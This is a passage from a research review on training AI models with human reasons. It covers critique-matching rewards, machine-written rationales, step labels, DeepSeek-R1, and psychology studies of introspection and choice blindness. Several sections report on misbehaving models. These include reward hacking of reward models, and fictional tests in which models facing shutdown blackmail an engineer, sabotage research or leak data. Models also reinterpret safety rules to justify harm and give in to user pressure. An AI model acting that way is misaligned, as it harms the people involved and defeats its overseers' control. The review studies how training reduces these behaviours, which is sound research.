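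"Flawed" here means different from one person's reasons. A model that finds a real error the person overlooked would also count as flawed, and the person's critique may be mistaken.

### The human data behind the comparison

The human critiques come from HelpSteer3, a collection that NVIDIA released in 2025. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes its 40,476 comparisons, which cover general questions, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. Three to five people judged each pair of responses, on a scale from the first being much better to the second being much better, and justified their choice in one or two sentences. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Science annotators had relevant degrees, and code annotators had worked as software engineers. Annotators could look facts up online but could not use language models.

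NVIDIA removed any comparison in which at least one annotator found neither output valid. For the rest, it kept the three judgements that agreed most closely, and dropped the comparison if these were still too far apart. Agreement among the remaining judgements is very high, at 0.89 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because of this filtering. The filtering also removed the comparisons on which annotators disagreed most, where their reasons would have been especially useful for telling disagreement from uncertainty.

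### Rewarding a matching critique

Wang, Wang and colleagues propose a training method, RM-NLHF, that also rewards the reward model for its critique. The rule has three main cases:

| Verdict | Critique matches the person's core points | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Either | 0 |
| Right | No | 1 |
| Right | Yes | 1 + λ |

λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the critique counts. Another model, GPT-5 mini, extracts the core points from both critiques and calculates an F1 score. This combines precision, the share of the model's points that match the person's, with recall, the share of the person's points that the model found:

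F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The critique passes if its F1 is above 0.5. Suppose the pharmacist's only core point about summary A is the wrong dose. A critique that mentions the dose and one irrelevant fault has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67 and it passes. A critique that mentions the dose and three irrelevant faults has an F1 of 0.4 and fails. Both critiques have a recall of 1, so if the reward depended on recall alone, a model could earn it by listing every fault it could think of. The researchers found that rewarding recall tended to cause reward hacking.

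They checked the matching method on 49 examples they had labelled themselves. GPT-5 mini's F1 score agreed with their labels on 42 (86 per cent), though with so few examples the true rate could plausibly be from 73 to 93 per cent. The human critique was useful. When the models judged critiques without one, GPT-5 mini agreed with the labels 49 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73 per cent.

Most preference data contain no human critiques, so the researchers trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the reward the matching rule would give, based on the outputs and the reward model's critique. MetaRM then scores critiques for comparisons that have only a label. It needs continual retraining because the reward model's critiques change during training, and an earlier MetaRM becomes less accurate at judging them. The researchers also tried using the matching rule where human critiques existed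 and rewarding only verdicts elsewhere. This did worse than ignoring the human critiques. They attribute the result to conflicting rewards, since critiques of the same quality received different rewards in different parts of the data.

### What the matching reward improved

The fairest comparison is with a model trained the same way on the same data but rewarded only for verdicts. At 7 billion parameters, that model averaged 61.6 per cent accuracy over seven tests, while the reward model that was also rewarded for its critiques averaged 63.4 and did better on every test. The paper gives the higher average as 64.8, which doesn't match its seven scores. Rewarding good critiques even when the verdict was wrong reduced the gain.

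The difference was larger when the researchers used each reward model to train a separate policy. Four judging models compared the policies' answers. On average, the policy trained with RM-NLHF won 52 per cent of the comparisons and lost 39 per cent. Its answers were also shorter, so a preference for long answers can't explain the result.

In another test, each reward model picked the program it rated best out of eight. RM-NLHF's picks were correct 86 per cent of the time and the verdict-only model's 75 per cent, which was worse than the 77 per cent for unselected programs. The verdict-only model's critiques relied on general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear", while RM-NLHF's more often used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable".

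A related experiment, also from Alibaba, supports the use of human reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split people's rationales from HelpSteer3 into separate points and asked 19 models to give their own five most important reasons. Even the best models recovered only about 40 per cent of the human points. OpenAI's o3-mini gave verdicts about as accurate as o3's but recovered only about half as many points.

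One task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters. Both models chose the answer that people preferred. o3-mini listed the heading "Under 100 Characters" as one of that answer's merits, while o3 pointed out that the other answer broke the limit. A reward model that relies on such headings would give high scores to a policy that learned to write them and ignore the limit.

Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the reward for the critique by the reward for the verdict, so a correct verdict with no matching reason gets no reward. They report that critiques trained this way recovered 37 per cent of the points humans made, up from 25 per cent. On two tests of reward models, the method scored 3 and 7 points higher than training on verdicts alone. They call right verdicts for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but the results don't show any attempt to deceive. *R-Align* (2026) uses the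 more neutral term "spurious correctness" for the same problem.

People's critiques are expensive, and *Judging the Justification* (2026) tries to do without them. Its method, DECERT, assesses whether a rationale is valid and whether it supports the verdict. When several rationales reach the same correct verdict, training favours the better ones. The paper reports improvements over other generative reward models. However, models that judged the 49 critiques unaided did poorly, which suggests that such assessments can be unreliable.

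### Rationales written by machines

Machines can also write the rationales that go into training. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, had language models explain existing preference labels, and then trained policies on both the labels and the explanations. They extended direct preference optimisation with one term:

total loss = preference loss − γ × log π(rationale | prompt, B preferred to A)

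The added term, weighted by γ, rewards the policy π for giving a high probability to the rationale when asked why B is better than A. This resembles the feedback modelling of Song and colleagues, but here the rationale explains a comparison between two outputs.

On one dataset, with GPT-4o judging every comparison, ordinary preference training needed about 9,000 pairs to beat the starting model 60 per cent of the time. With rationales, 3,000 pairs were enough, and the win rate eventually passed 66 per cent. Training with rationales also produced answers less than a fifth as long as ordinary preference training did, possibly because many of the rationales praised concise answers.

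The content of the rationales mattered a great deal. A policy trained on shuffled rationales, each explaining some other pair, won less than 1 per cent of comparisons with the policy trained on the correct ones. A policy trained on rationales with reversed meanings won 10 per cent. Models learned faster from general reasons, such as clarity, than from detailed reasons about particular answers, perhaps because general reasons apply to more examples.

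But a machine that explains a label has no access to the person's reasons for choosing it. If someone chose a large red box over a small blue one, the machine can only guess whether size or colour mattered. It will probably guess size, because its training text contains much more about choosing boxes for their size. Such a guess can help a model learn, but it comes from general knowledge and not from the person, so it would be wrong about anyone who chose the box for its colour. In one of the two datasets, UltraFeedback, even the preference labels came from GPT-4 rather than people.

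Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, add a filter to this approach. They start with pairs of generated images that people have labelled by preference. A large model sees the label and writes a rationale for it. The same model then tries to predict the label from only the images and the rationale, and the researchers discard the rationale if the model gets the label wrong. About 72 per cent of the rationales passed. The researchers trained a smaller model on these to write a rationale and a verdict without seeing any label.

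The filter removes rationales that contradict the label, but it can't identify the person's actual reason. If someone preferred a large red box, both "the red box is better" and "the large box is better" would pass. When the researchers trained the smaller model on the large model's judgements without this procedure, its accuracy on two tests was 57 and 63 per cent, compared with 64 and 80 per cent for the full method. Since the full method also used people's labels, these gaps don't measure how much the rationales contributed.

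### Letting people correct what a model has inferred

Another option is to let a model propose the reasons and have people correct them. Movva and colleagues (2025) used automatic methods to find and name features that accompany people's judgements in existing datasets. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas also name such features, then let people edit what the model has inferred about them.

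In their method, a language model first writes reasons for choosing each option in many sample pairs. It then groups the reasons into a few named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films, and compares options on each one. For each dimension, the method finds the direction in the options' vectors that best predicts these comparisons. With ten dimensions, ten weights represent a person's preferences, whereas the full vectors have 4,096 numbers.

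After a person chooses between two films, the system might infer that they "love" emotional depth and "aren't into" action. The person can remove an inference or move it to another level. The system uses these corrections to form a starting estimate of the weights, then adjusts it based on the person's choices.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two experiments with preregistered main analyses. In one, 450 people judged moral dilemmas, and in the other, 449 people chose films. Each person made 20 choices. The figures below are percentage-point changes in the model's accuracy at predicting choices it hadn't seen.

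| Change | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions in place of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding feedback that keeps or removes inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding feedback that changes the level of inferences | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions in which the options vary most, was about as accurate as the named dimensions for films and slightly less accurate for dilemmas. It doesn't name the directions it finds, so the first row isn't evidence that words improve prediction. The named dimensions did make the model readable without reducing accuracy. People's corrections did add information, but their advantage over choices alone was largest after only a few choices and shrank as people made more.

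For films, keeping or removing inferences made predictions slightly less accurate, though the drop could be due to chance. Yet people preferred the resulting description of their tastes to the one based on choices alone, and rated its predictions as more accurate. So people's approval is not enough to show that a description is correct. A developer would also have to test it, for example by changing the feature it names and checking whether the model's score changes.

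The method may be harder to apply to the outputs of language models. Wojtowicz and colleagues found fifteen dimensions for these, including conciseness, structure and depth, but they captured only 6 per cent of the variation between answers. For films and for moral dilemmas, ten dimensions captured about 15 per cent. The researchers did not run a test with people to see whether correcting inferences about language model answers improves predictions.

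## Experiments that judge or teach the model's own reasoning

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, describe a neural network that sorted images of sugar beet leaves into healthy and diseased ones with 99 per cent accuracy. The task is hard, so the researchers were suspicious. They mapped the image regions that influenced each answer and found that the network identified diseased samples by the agar, the nutrient jelly under the leaves, even when the leaf had visible spots. Agar under infected leaves reflected light differently, so the network could rely on it in the laboratory but not in a field.

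Marking the network's answers right or wrong could have done little to correct this, because nearly all of them were right, so the feedback had to address the reasons for the answers.

### Correcting an explanation when the answer is right

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had already shown how to turn this kind of correction into a training penalty. A person marks the parts of an input that shouldn't affect the answer. Training then calculates the input gradient, which is how fast the model's output changes when each part of the input changes slightly, and adds a penalty at the marked parts:

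total loss = penalty for wrong labels + λ × (sum of the squared gradients at the marked parts)

λ sets how much the reasons count. If brightening an agar pixel changes the output at a rate of 2, that pixel adds 4λ to the loss. If brightening it changes nothing, it adds nothing. The method doesn't reward large gradients on the leaf, because even a part that matters can have a gradient near zero when the model is already confident.

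Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images, for example 180 for a 3 and 80 for a 7, but was random in the test images. The network got 99.6 per cent of the training images right but only 55 per cent of the test images. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised its test accuracy to about 96 per cent, the same as for digits without squares.

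Corrections can also reduce the number of examples a model needs. In another test, a network could classify small coloured images by either of two rules, one of which used only the four corner pixels. When the researchers marked all the other pixels as irrelevant, the network reached 95 per cent accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without the marks. Marking the corners as irrelevant forced the network to learn the other rule, which seems to be harder, and its accuracy was lower until it had many more examples.

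For the sugar beet, a plant scientist decided that the background was never a good reason for a diagnosis. This one decision supplied the marks for every image. Schramowski and colleagues then retrained the network with a version of the penalty, and tested both networks on the original images and on images with the background replaced:

| Test images | Original network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
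| Original agar | 99% | 95% |
| Agar replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Agar replaced by the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

A test on the original images alone would have suggested that the correction made the network worse. On the last set, the original network did no better than chance. The corrected network also lost accuracy when the agar changed, so it may still have used the background a little, although the artificial images could have disrupted it in other ways. The researchers couldn't stop a similar network that had only ordinary colour photographs from using the background. The original images recorded many more wavelengths, and the corrected network relied mainly on light outside the range of the photographs.

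Some models have no gradients to penalise. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) describes a method called explanatory interactive learning that works for any classifier. The model shows a person an example, its answer and its explanation. If the answer is wrong, the person corrects it. If the answer is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts of the example that shouldn't have counted. The program then adds copies of the example to the training data, with the marked parts randomised and the label unchanged.

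On pictures of clothing with misleading corner patches, accuracy without corrections was 48 per cent. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised it to 82 per cent, and adding three raised it to 85, about the same as with the gradient penalty. The copies are ordinary labelled examples, so the model's explanation helps mainly by showing which feature is spurious.

The corrections in this test came from a program that always marked the right parts. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that the approach assumes accurate explanations from the model and accurate corrections from people. They add that even scientific experts don't always know the right reasons.

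Explanations made of words are harder to correct. In *Improving Neural Model Performance through Natural Language Feedback on Their Explanations*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2021) worked with a model that drew graphs of causes and effects to help answer questions such as whether bigger waves make rocks on a coast more likely to shrink. Two judges looked at 100 graphs and found that 70 per cent repeated information in several places. The judges found the checking difficult, so the researchers wrote a program to describe the repetitions in words and trained a second model to repair graphs using these descriptions.

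The repairs cut the average number of repeated entries from 2.1 to 1.3 per graph. A classifier that used the repaired graphs was more accurate than one that used the originals, by 0.7 points on one set of questions and 1.0 points on another. The paper calls the descriptions human feedback, but the program wrote them, and they were about repetition, not accuracy. The model that drew the graphs received no further training, so the experiment improved its explanations without changing how it reasons.

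### Labelling the steps of a solution

A worked solution in mathematics is easier to correct than a map or a graph because each step is a claim that a person can check. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label the steps in solutions that a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 had written to competition problems. They labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative one. A step label locates the error, but it is still a verdict because it doesn't include an explanation of what is wrong.

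The researchers used about 800,000 of these labels to train a process-supervised reward model, which predicts after each step whether a person would call that step correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities, so one step that is probably wrong gives the whole solution a low score. If the reward model gives the three steps behind the doubled painkiller dose probabilities of 0.98, 0.05 and 0.90, the score is 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.90, or about 0.04. A solution with probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97 scores about 0.90. An outcome-supervised reward model instead learns to predict whether the final answer is right, so it must learn which steps tend to lead to wrong answers without labels for individual steps.

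A year earlier, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) had compared the two kinds of supervision on school mathematics, using a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The outcome-supervised policy saw five worked examples in its prompt, wrote its own solutions, and trained on those that reached the right answer. The process-supervised policy trained on full solutions that people had written.

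At test time, each policy wrote 96 solutions to a problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. Raters then looked for faulty steps in 200 solutions with correct answers. In each bracketed range, the lower figure includes only solutions that both raters faulted, and the upper figure includes all solutions that at least one rater faulted.

| Policy trained on | Solution chosen by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
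|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| People's solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Final answers | Outcome-supervised reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| People's solutions | Outcome-supervised reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| People's solutions | Process-supervised reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |

With majority voting, the two policies gave nearly the same number of wrong answers, but the outcome-supervised policy reached right answers through faulty steps 1.7 times as often as the other. One problem was to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The policy wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got the correct answer of 12, so outcome supervision marks the solution as correct.

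The overlapping ranges show how often raters disagreed about what counts as a faulty step. The better policy learned by imitating people's solutions, so the difference between the policies is mostly not due to step labels. The last two rows of the table isolate the effect of the step labels, which reduced each kind of error by less than a point. Uesato and colleagues then trained policies against the two reward models, and the results were again nearly equal.

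The outcome-supervised reward model seems to have learned to judge steps by itself. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85 per cent of the time, but only 77 per cent of the time with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may not hold outside mathematics, where a bad step can improve the outcome. For example, a model might get better satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

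Lightman and colleagues found a larger benefit from step labels. They measured how often each reward model picked a solution with the right final answer, and didn't train a policy. The process-supervised reward model picked a right one for 78.2 per cent of 500 competition problems when choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and clearly outperformed the outcome-supervised reward model and a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions per question, it scored 72.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 for the outcome-supervised reward model and 61.3 for the majority vote.

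These two reward models were trained on different solutions, which makes the comparison less direct, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment that varied only the type of label. They couldn't afford enough human labels for this, so they used the large process-supervised reward model to label the solutions instead. Step labels produced a better reward model than outcome labels at every size of training set. Both kinds of label gave the same information about a correct solution, since every step was right. Step labels added only the location of the first error in an incorrect solution, so that information must account for the gain.

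Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier study to scale. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, compared with 75,000 in the later study, and a small number of step labels does about as well as a large number of outcome labels. Each label was also about 2.6 times as effective when labeling concentrated on wrong solutions that a reward model had rated highly.

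Neither result shows that step labels improve a policy's reasoning. Lightman and colleagues checked only final answers, and the study that did count faulty steps found little benefit from the labels. Step labels also take more human work, because people have to read every step up to the first mistake, while a program can check the final answers to these problems.

### Why DeepSeek rewarded only the answer

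The best-known reasoning model of early 2025 was trained without step labels. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training an initial version, R1-Zero, with GRPO and two rewards. One rewarded a correct final answer, which a program checked, and the other rewarded putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition mathematics exam, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

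The researchers decided against reward models of either kind for reasoning tasks. They had observed that policies learn to exploit such models in large-scale training, and retraining the reward model to keep up takes a lot of computing and complicates the process. They also suspected that human patterns of reasoning might stop the policy from finding better ones. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, reports that the team tried and abandoned process-supervised reward models early on. The team ran into reward hacking, and also had difficulty defining a single step in general reasoning and judging whether an intermediate step was correct.

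DeepSeek's later training supports the worry about reward hacking. For general requests, where no program can check the answer, DeepSeek trained the full R1 model with reward models. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because the researchers found that using them for longer might lead to reward hacking. The report shows that rewarding answers can be enough for high scores, but it doesn't show that this works better than training on step labels, because it doesn't compare R1-Zero with an equally large model trained that way.

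R1-Zero could already solve about one exam problem in six, so verdicts on its answers were informative from the start.

R1-Zero gave good answers, but its reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the full model, the researchers added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward slightly reduced performance, but they kept it because people preferred the result. The reward makes the reasoning easier to read but does not measure whether it is correct.

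AI companies have since begun to scale up training on outcomes across a growing variety of tasks, according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Some newer methods still give feedback on parts of an output, but calculate it instead of asking people. SDPO calculates feedback for individual words, and other methods score each step by comparing success rates before and after it.

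Neither calculation needs a separate reward model, so both avoid part of DeepSeek's objection. But a success rate measures whether a step is useful, and a useful step can still be unsound. A lucky guess at the painkiller dose would earn credit, although a pharmacist labelling the steps would reject it.

### Answers that explain a refusal

Developers can also write the reasons into the examples a model learns from. Kutasov and colleagues did this at Anthropic after an earlier study found that AI models, including the company's Claude 4, sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model about to be shut down can blackmail the engineer responsible. The main tests gave the model a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before further training, Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions 22 per cent of the time.

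The researchers first generated thousands of dilemmas that closely resembled the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 answers that avoided the harmful action. The rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then generated new answers with extra instructions in the prompt, for example to admit uncertainty, act openly and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instructions before training, so this was a form of self-distillation. The new answers also avoided the harmful action, but discussed the ethics of the situation more often. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

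| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Answers that avoid the harmful action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| The advice, without the final rewriting | About 3 million tokens | 19% |

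(Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes.)

Both sets of answers showed harmless behaviour, so something else in them must explain the drop from 15 to 3 per cent. The amount of data can't explain it either, because the researchers got similar results when they cut each set they retested to exactly 8,000 examples. They conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. This is plausible, but the extra instructions may also have changed the tone of the answers, or what the model did in place of the harmful action. Training on the same answers with the explanations deleted would separate these effects.

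Training on 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the tests. This is the more surprising result, because in the advice examples a user faces the dilemma and asks what to do, while in the tests the model itself has to act. Training on advice also gave the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of the model's behaviour.

Claude wrote these examples in stages. It started from one section of Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude, and invented a user with a difficult problem, such as how to settle a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. It then revised the user's question and wrote an answer, with an instruction to follow the constitution. Finally, it reviewed the conversation alongside the section and rewrote the answer to fit the section better.

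Without revising the question, the rate was 2 per cent, which is little different. Without rewriting the answer, it rose to 19 per cent, barely better than no training. Advice about dilemmas was therefore not enough by itself, even from a model instructed to follow the constitution. The rewritten answers are refinements, with the constitution in place of a critique. But rewriting could improve the advice as well as the explanation for it, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons either.

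A model trained on dilemmas that resemble a test can do well on that test and still misbehave in unfamiliar situations, so a good score is weak evidence of how it will behave there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models, which were trained with the newer methods. Those models differed in other ways too, so the newer methods may not explain the whole difference.

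Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. The stories describe the reasoning behind the characters' decisions. In one experiment, training on a large set of both documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In separate runs, the benefits of training on the documents survived later reinforcement learning. The researchers aren't sure that the narrated reasoning is necessary, since any stories about kind and ethical AI might have the same effect.

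In all of this work, a developer studied its own models, mostly with its own tests. The researchers say that other companies might get different results, and that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. The models' extended thinking was off in the datasets of refusals and advice, so "reasoning" there means the explanation the user sees. The experiments measure whether training on such explanations changes what a model does, but they don't establish whether the explanations are faithful.

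### Teaching the reasons before the behaviour

A model trained to prefer cream cheese to Brie might learn to favour affordable things, American things, or just certain cheeses. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) test whether stating a reason for the preference can determine which of these the model learns. They wrote two versions of a model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave. One explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by a liking for American culture.

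The researchers trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on machine-written documents discussing the first spec, and another on documents discussing the second. They call this stage midtraining because it falls between training on general text and training on examples of behaviour. Both copies then trained on the same cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

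The cheese examples were ambiguous in the same way as the large red box, and here the reason resolved the ambiguity without any change to the examples. Models trained on the documents alone also moved towards the intended values. The effect was stronger with both, so the cheese examples must have reinforced whichever value the documents had supplied.

Li, Wichers and colleagues then tried midtraining on dilemmas like Anthropic's, in which the model manages a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and could leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means. Midtraining followed by training on simple conversations that fitted the spec reduced harmful behaviour from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B, and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B.

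For comparison, they used the first stage of deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues introduced at OpenAI in 2024. This stage trains a model on examples that apply the developer's written rules in a chain of thought before giving an answer. With this stage alone, the rates were 48 and 14 per cent. The comparison leaves out the full method's later reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how well deliberative alignment works as OpenAI uses it.

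The advantage of midtraining also depends on the number of examples. With midtraining, Qwen3-32B needed only a tenth as many chain-of-thought examples to do equally well, though this doesn't count the 41 million tokens of documents it was trained on beforehand. With enough examples, harmful behaviour fell close to zero with or without midtraining, and the test could no longer measure a difference.

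Midtraining may also help developers avoid training directly on chains of thought, since it outperformed the chain-of-thought examples even when the conversations that followed it contained no chain of thought. Training on chains of thought directly could reduce monitorability, which is how well a reader can tell from the reasoning what the model is doing.

These experiments used models from outside Anthropic, which makes it less likely that the benefits of teaching reasons are specific to Claude. But they aren't an independent check, because the work came out of an Anthropic programme and Kutasov was one of its advisers.

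A spec with reasons is longer than a bare list of rules, so the improvement could come from the extra detail. To test this, the researchers wrote three specs based on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one divided them into many narrower rules until it was as long as the explained version. All three used the same amount of training text. Both longer specs reduced harmful behaviour compared with the bare rules, so more detailed instructions can help even without reasons.

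The explanations had a clearer advantage in reducing how often models reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20 per cent of the time when trained on the bare rules, 12 per cent with the narrower rules and 2 per cent with the explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 per cent. A model that has learned what a rule is for seems less likely to misuse it in this way.

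## Studies of people who give reasons and people who read a model's reasons

ReCouPLe's tests used reasons that were always correct, but people's reasons may not be. A pharmacist who prefers summary B "because B gives the right dose" is claiming both that B gives the right dose and that this is why she prefers it. Anyone can check the first claim against the leaflet, but no document can confirm the second. Psychologists have tested claims like the second since the 1970s by setting up choices in which they control one of the causes.

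### Plausible causes and actual ones

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings displayed in a row. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when the researchers asked for reasons, and virtually everyone said no when asked whether it could have mattered.

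In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", then did tasks such as naming a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the related answer (here "Tide") from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

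People also named causes that had no effect. The researchers gave 152 students an extract from a novel in which a baby drowns, with or without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage made no measurable difference to how moving the students found the extract, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, as an outsider would, rather than by observing its cause. These explanations are right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible.

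The evidence has limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Even with no position effect, about a quarter of the shoppers would have chosen the rightmost pair, so the experiment doesn't show which ones gave a false reason.

If annotators behave like the shoppers, their rationales will seldom mention spurious features such as length. Few people would write that they chose a summary because it was longer, so the pharmacist might write "right dose" whichever feature swayed her. Her reason would still be useful, because it tells the developer what she thinks should count. A reason does harm when it is wrong about the outputs as well as about what swayed her. If both summaries give the right dose, but she picks the longer one and writes that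 it is more accurate, a method that relies on her reason would train the reward model to find a difference in accuracy that isn't there.

### Reasons for choices nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when an individual gives false reasons. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

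People noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raises the share to at most 26 per cent. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more often, but the similarity of the faces made no difference. People explained the swapped choices with as much detail, emotion and confidence as their real ones. Some explanations mentioned features that only the wrong face had. Others were true only of the original choice, as when a person shown a solemn face said that she had smiled. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Hall (2010) also found it for tastes and smells. People noticed no more than a third of those swaps overall, and no more than half even when cinnamon-apple replaced bitter grapefruit.

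In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the test with people who compared AI answers. Each of 50 online participants judged 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preference labels. Four times per participant, when they were asked to justify a choice, the page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. Participants did not object to 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

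The 91 per cent figure probably overstates how many people were unaware of the swap. The page didn't display the two answers together, and the language models that coded the responses counted one as a detection only if it said explicitly that the displayed answer was the wrong one. Nine participants who had never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Participants also agreed with the dataset's labels only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so many may have had no strong preference to remember. Wu notes that in earlier studies people detected between a third and a half of swaps in their own moral and political positions.

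Wu concludes that preference labels are less stable than RLHF assumes. But people in this experiment chose before the swap, and real annotation sites don't switch the answers. The result is more informative about written reasons than about preference labels. An annotator who has to justify a choice may describe the merits of whatever text is on the screen. That description can be accurate and useful as a critique, but it isn't evidence of why the annotator made the choice.

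Replacing the annotators with language models creates a different weakness. Wu had fifteen models choose between answers and then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this in no more than 1.5 per cent of trials, and the other six in 4 to 33 per cent. Being able to reread their own reasons helped some of the models. When they had given only a choice without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. When the user said that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model gave in 91 per cent of the time.

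### Judgements that change when people look for reasons

Wilson and Schooler (1991), *Thinking too much*, studied people who gave reasons before making a judgment, rather than after it as in the experiments so far. The researchers asked 49 students to taste and rate five strawberry jams. Half first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about their choice of university subject. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the correlation between the students' ranking and that of trained tasters was 0.55 for students who didn't give reasons for liking or disliking the jams and 0.11 for those who did.

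The usual explanation is that people give extra weight to whatever is easy to put into words. A student may find it easier to write "chunky" than to describe a jam's flavour, and then rate the jam on its texture. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a judgement formed this way might be better informed and less impulsive, but argue that it can still have bad consequences, because people often choose well enough without analysing their preferences.

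The MIT Press Reader raises several objections to the popular lesson that too much thinking is harmful. Expert tasters have a vocabulary for jam that students lack. The students' ratings closely matched their written reasons, so the reasons reflected their final judgements. Most students tasted all five jams before writing anything and may have forgotten some of the flavours. In an early version, five students wrote their reasons after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to prove anything. A student can also sincerely prefer a jam that experts dislike.

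The jam study suggests that the order of the questions matters in annotation. If the pharmacist has to write her reasons first, she will probably compare the summary with the leaflet, and if she then changes her verdict, the new one is likely to be better. But an annotator who first has to explain why a story is moving may favour whichever story has merits that are easy to name. Developers can avoid this by asking for the verdict first, but annotators then give their reasons after the fact, as participants did in the choice blindness experiments.

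### Choices that people can explain

People are much better at reporting how they weighed attributes that they were deliberately comparing. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had each participant make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. Each option had nine listed attributes, such as size and nearby traffic for a home. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights calculated from the choices.

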